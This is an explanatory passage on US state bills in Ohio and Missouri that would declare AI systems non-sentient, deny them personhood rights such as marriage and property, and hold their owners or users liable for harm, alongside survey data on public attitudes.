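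Later bills deal with AI directly. In September 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in Ohio's legislature, introduced a bill that would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. He said he wanted to prevent AI from gaining a human's legal powers as it came to act more like a human, such as an AI "spouse" making a person's medical or financial decisions. The bill would also hold people, such as an AI system's owner or user, responsible for harm the system causes. The title of a Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, combines the same ideas.

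The case for keeping people responsible doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. If a court could hold the AI system itself liable, the company behind it might avoid paying. Most of the public in the Dreksler survey wanted a conscious AI system to be held responsible for its own actions, but they may not have considered that this could let its maker avoid liability. Declaring AI non-sentient is harder to justify, because a legislature can decide a machine's legal status but not whether it has feelings.

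Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public about these bills. Since only about a third of Americans would give even a conscious AI system civil and political rights, most would probably accept a ban on personhood. Such a ban could still allow the protections that more people support. In Ohio, for example, animals aren't legal persons, but cruelty to them is a crime.
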